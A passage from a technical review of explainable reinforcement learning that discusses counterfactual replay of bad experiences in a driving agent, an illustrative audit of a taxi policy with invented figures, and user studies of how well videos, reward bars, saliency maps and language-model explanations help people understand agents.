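| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Bad experiences made a large difference in some stages and almost none in others. In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing just the penalties did more harm than removing the experiences entirely, probably because a dangerous action still earns reward for progress, so its value can rise without the penalty. Bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in the full task, and there was no comparison run that changed an equal number of ordinary updates, so some of the drop may come from the amount of data changed.

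To explain a single decision, Irfan and colleagues start with a run where FULL succeeds and SKIP or NEUTRALIZE fails. They find the latest of the failing version's last ten decisions where FULL would have acted differently, and label FULL's action A and the failing version's action B. They then search for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal changes FULL's choice. If the failing version is NEUTRALIZE, they remove the penalties from those experiences instead of removing the experiences themselves.

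In one example, FULL steers left and brakes (A) instead of accelerating straight ahead (B). In training episode 435, B had taken the car off the road from the same state. The effect of that one update on the preference is:

| Version of the log | Q(A) − Q(B) | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 | A |
| Without the penalty for that update | 0.48 | A |
| Without that update | −1.49 | B |

The penalty accounts for 5.66 of the 7.63 total change. The remaining 1.97 comes from the rest of the experience, including the run ending there.

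For each of the 47 decisions, the search found a group of experiences whose removal changed the choice, and in 46 of them FULL switched to B. The median group contained one experience. Removing the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere never changed the choice. Removing ordinary experiences of B in the same state changed it in 6 of 26 cases, so some decisions also depended on uneventful driving.

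The 46 switches are not very surprising, because SKIP and NEUTRALIZE had already chosen B in these states, so removing enough bad experiences or penalties was bound to produce it. The small number of removals needed is more informative, though near ties between action values may partly explain it. In the full task, the median gap between the two highest action values was only 0.009. Four of the 47 decisions were exact ties, which the agent broke by taking the first action on its list.

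The researchers also tested whether these decisions affected the driving. They let the failing version drive up to the explained decision, then handed control to FULL. FULL reached the goal in three of nine valid runs, but in none after they removed the explaining experiences from its log. In the other six, FULL took control one to four steps before the car left the road, too late to recover. Nine runs are too few to estimate how often the explained decision matters. In its own successful runs, FULL passed through the explained state in only 38 of 140 cases, so many of the explanations concern situations it usually avoided.

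D'BEAST provides causal evidence, because changing a logged event changes the values and then the choice. But it holds the rest of the log fixed, whereas an agent retrained without a logged crash would also have explored differently. Exact replay also requires a table of values. For neural networks, Rachum and colleagues discuss a method by Hu and colleagues that scores each training record by whether its update pushed the policy towards or away from an action. The scores cover only one round of training, so they miss a record's effect on the data collected later. They also don't show what the policy would have done without that record.

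### A worked audit

This example audit uses invented results for the taxi in the first town. The policy is a network trained with PPO. The explanation comes from the critic with the misassigned parts: "The taxi headed for the passenger because this returns 1.38 more than refuelling. It saves 1.54 in time, loses 0.16 in fares and adds no risk of running dry."

| Check | Numbers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
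| Is the action better? | Critic: +1.38. Average of 1,600 rollouts per action: +1.44 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.91) | Yes |
| Are the parts correct? | Fare: critic −0.16, rollouts +1.49. Running dry: critic 0, rollouts −1.59 | No |
| Does the policy's preference match the return difference? | In 184 of 200 states. Always heading for the passenger would match in 185 | Inconclusive |
| Does the policy switch when refuelling is better? | With a 30% risk of running dry, refuelling returns 5.1 more. The policy refuels in 3 of 50 such states | No |

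A corrected explanation would be: "Heading for the passenger has an expected return about 1.4 higher than refuelling, despite a one-in-ten risk of running out of fuel. But the policy also heads for the passenger when refuelling is clearly better, so the higher return does not explain its choice." The taxi made the right decision on this trip, but the operator should still retrain the policy with more runs that start low on fuel.

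## Testing whether people understand the policy better

The corrected explanation of the taxi's choice is true, but the operator may still misread it. Checking this requires testing the explanation on people, and such tests are uncommon. Towers and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study. Many studies that do involve people only ask them how satisfied they are or how well they think they understood.

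### Questions with a right answer

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a test should measure what an explanation enables people to do. Ratings record opinions, and they can change with the wording of a question or the mix of people answering it. For debugging, the paper suggests tasks such as these:

- Predict the agent's next action. This is easy to score, but people may guess correctly, and one action reveals little about a plan that takes hundreds of steps.
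- Pick the agent's goal from a list. The researcher has to train a separate agent for each goal.
- Say what would have to change for the agent to act differently.

Ranking an agent's priorities is a more fine-grained version of the second task. Finding a planted fault is closer to a developer's work.

A test of understanding has to ask what the agent will do in a new state, because an explanation that compares two actions already names the one the agent chose. For example, after reading about the taxi's trip to the passenger, the operator could predict where the taxi will go with even less fuel. The policy in the audit will usually still head for the passenger, so an operator who expects it to refuel has misunderstood it, even if the explanation seemed clear.

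### Ranking an agent's priorities

Amitai and colleagues tested COViz, which shows the futures after two actions side by side, on its own and together with reward bars. They trained three simulated cars that put different weights on changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw four situations for each car, then judged which of two rewards had more weight for that car. After exclusions, the first study had 115 people, who each saw one kind of explanation, and the second had 49, who each saw all three kinds. Satisfaction is on a scale from 1 to 7.

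| Shown to participants | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 | Satisfaction, study 1 | Satisfaction, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.31 | – | 5.4 | – |
| Videos of both futures | 0.42 | 0.40 | 4.9 | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| Videos and bars | 0.64 | 0.63 | 5.29 | 5.04 |

In both studies, videos and bars together did significantly better than either alone, and the difference between videos and bars was not significant. In the first study, the combination helped most with a car whose two largest rewards were for changing lanes and being in the right-hand lane. One manoeuvre can earn both rewards, so a video alone can't show which one led to the manoeuvre.

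The paper describes videos and bars as each better than random, but it doesn't give the score for guessing. If every question has two answers, as the sample question does, guessing would score 0.5 on average, and only videos and bars together scored higher than that.

People's satisfaction did not match their accuracy. In the first study, the people who saw neither explanation gave the highest average rating and the fewest correct answers, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In the second study, 57% ranked the videos first and 53% ranked the combination last, even though the combination had helped them most. One participant called it too confusing. The second study always showed the combination last, so practice may have raised its score, but accuracy with the combination was almost the same in the first study, which did not have this problem.

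Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, varied the reward bars and the choice of situations separately in two studies, one on the highway and one on Pacman. Participants either saw the bars or didn't, and the situations were either frequent ones or ones that the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm had selected for a large gap between the best and worst action. The bars helped people identify the agent's priorities, and helped more than the selection did. HIGHLIGHTS helped in Pacman, and adding it to the bars was useful when an agent's preferences differed only slightly. The bars helped even though people who had them saw still images, while people without them saw short videos.

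The Pacman study also shows that an answer key that ranks objects by their reward values can mark correct answers wrong. An ordinary pill was worth 1 point and a power pill 5, but an agent trained on these rewards concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contains so many.

Both papers took their bars from HRA, whose parts can each assume a different policy. So although the studies show that people can read priorities from bars, they don't show that the bars were accurate.

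### Recognising a goal

The 2025 test in which people used a chart of expected rewards to identify a Ms. Pacman agent's goal also covered three other kinds of explanation. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each kind and rated from 1 to 5 how well it helped them understand. Guessing would have scored 25% on the questions.

| Explanation | Correct | Self-rated understanding |
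|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Chart and summary of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People answered most accurately with the video, followed by the chart, the two explanations that cover the future. Only with the video were answers clearly better than guessing for every goal, and 44 people got at least three of their four answers right with it, compared with nine for the chart. People rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the video, although their answers with it were close to guessing in accuracy. They rated the chart lowest, even though it ranked second for accuracy.

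People were also often wrong when they were most confident. Of the 48 answers they gave with the highest confidence after reading about the next action, only 21% were correct. When people saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals, which suggests that the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choices differ from those people think are important.

Video did much better here than in the COViz studies, probably because the task was easier to do from video. A few seconds of video can show that an agent is hunting ghosts, but it is harder to see which of two rewards carries more weight for a car that collects both.

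### Finding a fault

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory study with 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

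People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005), but people who saw only one did not. When the researchers pooled the groups, seeing bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012), while the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Success at predicting the next attack varied greatly between decisions, and no group clearly improved with practice.

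The agent wrongly predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side, even after actions that attacked the enemy, because it had learned its values while still exploring. Only eight people noticed this fault, and all eight had seen the bars. This is evidence that the bars helped, but most people who saw them still missed the fault. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying. Of the 15 people who noticed this, ten had seen the maps.

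In a 2025 experiment, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* asked 70 people to work out why an agent had failed to make coffee in a game-like kitchen after the researchers moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 participants also saw pictures of what the agent had expected at those moments. Those 37 identified the cause 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the others and one time in 16 for random guessing. They also reported less mental effort than the others and took no longer.

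This is a large effect on a practical task, but the pictures nearly revealed the answer. The agents had trained in a fixed layout, so the task was largely to spot differences between the expected scene and the real one. The pictures also answer the altered-state question, so the experiment doesn't show that comparing two actions' returns would help as much.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search for the evidence themselves by describing how a clip starts and ends, such as one where a car begins in lane 1 behind another vehicle and finishes in lane 4. The researchers planted a fault that made the car try to cause collisions once it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. Eight graduate students investigated with the search tool, and five watched clips that HIGHLIGHTS had selected.

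Four of the eight searchers found the exact trigger, compared with one of the five viewers. The viewers started with better guesses, but their average score fell from 2.0 to 1.4 out of 3 as they watched more clips, while the searchers' rose from 1.0 to 1.9. In interviews, several viewers complained that they couldn't find clips to test their ideas. That is a plausible reason why searching might work better, but thirteen people are too few to establish that it does.

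### Predicting the next action

Few studies have directly tested contrastive explanations on people. Madumal and colleagues explain a choice by comparing causal chains. They showed people a series of these explanations, then asked them to predict what the agent would do next and rate their trust in it. Van der Waa and colleagues asked people which explanation they preferred, which can't show whether they understood the policy better.

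*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared contrastive and complete descriptions of whole policies. Participants memorised a simple rule for how a character called Alice moves through a maze. They then used decision trees to predict another player's moves. A complete tree always gave the move, while a contrastive tree sometimes gave "same as Alice" instead. The analysis included the 51 of 87 people who passed the practice questions.

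Accuracy was between 72% and 92% in every condition, with no significant differences, so the main measure was speed:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052, complete tree ahead) |
| Small | Large | Complete |
| Large | Large | Complete |
| Large | Small | No significant difference |

The contrast never produced a significant benefit, even when it made the tree much smaller. Recalling Alice's rule may have taken as much time as the smaller tree saved. The largest trees had only ten end points, so a contrast might still help with a policy whose full description would fill several pages.

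These results concern whole policies rather than single decisions, and they don't contradict the idea that why-questions imply an alternative. But they suggest that readers shouldn't have to remember the alternative. An explanation can show in full what follows each action and then point out the difference.

### Explanations written by language models

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. They trained a decision tree to copy an agent's behaviour. For each decision, a language model turned the tree's rules for that situation into a short explanation. The 29 participants predicted the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation.

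The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about four, so someone who would otherwise have been right half the time would be right about 80% of the time. There was no significant difference between these explanations and ones written by a human expert.

Two other versions did much worse than the main one. One gave the language model recorded states and actions instead of the rules, and the other put the rules into a fixed template without a language model. The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times higher with the main version than with the first, and 18 times higher than with the second. These ratios suggest that people predicted worse with either one than with no explanation. The template contained the same rules as the main version, so the wording mattered a great deal.

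Preferences again did not match accuracy. People showed no significant preference for the successful explanations over the ones based on recorded actions. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it because it could have been true of another agent.

Participants also marked statements they thought were false, and their marks had no significant relationship with the actual errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect invented facts. The 95% interval is wide, running from odds about four times lower to odds ten times higher, so readers may have some ability to catch mistakes, but the results give no evidence that they do so reliably.

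These explanations described the rules behind an action, not its expected return. *TalkToAgent* does use a language model to describe decomposed returns and alternative futures, but its developers, not users, judged the explanations.

### How far the results reach

Several methods in this field have not been tested on users. Ruggeri and colleagues compared the event probabilities from Temporal Policy Decomposition with exact values but did not test whether people could use them. Lin and colleagues did not test their predicted outcomes on users either. Reward bars have the most evidence, although none of these studies tested the shortened lists of gains and losses that Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed.

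The existing tests use a few small games. Three of the papers use the same simulated highway, and two use versions of Pacman. The researchers often trained the agents to have clearly different goals so that each question would have a definite answer. A real policy may have several overlapping aims, and its developer may not know the right answer.

Most participants were recruited online and paid a few dollars. The first COViz study excluded 22% of its participants and Narayanan and colleagues excluded 41% of theirs, so the results describe people who were willing and able to follow the instructions. Amitai, Amir and Avni chose graduate students for their fault-finding task partly because online workers have an incentive to finish quickly. A plant operator would have more time and know the system better, but might have firm expectations that an explanation has to overcome.

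The null results are also uncertain. With 30 people in each group and one yes-or-no question per person, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 35 percentage points. Asking each person more questions makes smaller differences easier to detect, but the COViz studies could still have missed a moderate difference between videos and bars.

The most dependable finding is that people's ratings and confidence are poor measures of their understanding. Different research groups found this with videos, charts and written explanations, in different tasks. The exact scores are unlikely to carry over to other systems, so a team that gets 64% on a highway task can infer little about how well its explanations would work in a hospital.

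### What to show, and to whom

For someone without technical training, it makes sense for the explanation to start with what happens after each action, using a short video or a sentence or two. The taxi's operator might read: "The taxi went straight to the passenger. This saves two steps compared with refuelling first, but it has a one-in-ten chance of running out of fuel. Refuelling first would have avoided that risk." Reward bars can follow on the next screen. Amitai and colleagues suggest revealing information in stages like this because they suspect that so many people ranked the combination last due to mental overload. This order is a reasonable starting point, but nobody in these studies tested it.

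The studies used between three and six reward types, and none of them varied the number to find out which works best. Three or four bars are a sensible default for a general audience, with the smallest bars merged under "other" unless they show safety risks. A chart with 40 time steps is better suited to developers, given how poorly the volunteers did with one.

Developers looking for a fault need more control. They should be able to choose the state and the alternative action, search for similar situations and see the uncertainty of each estimate. A fixed selection of dramatic moments may never include the case that would disprove their theory about the fault.

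If a language model writes the explanation, it should work from calculated figures, and these should appear beside the text. A program should check every number in the text against them before anyone reads it. Even with these checks, a few intended users should try to predict what the policy will do in new states, including some where it makes mistakes. Comparing their predictions with those of people who saw only a recording of the agent shows whether the explanation helped them predict the policy's behaviour.
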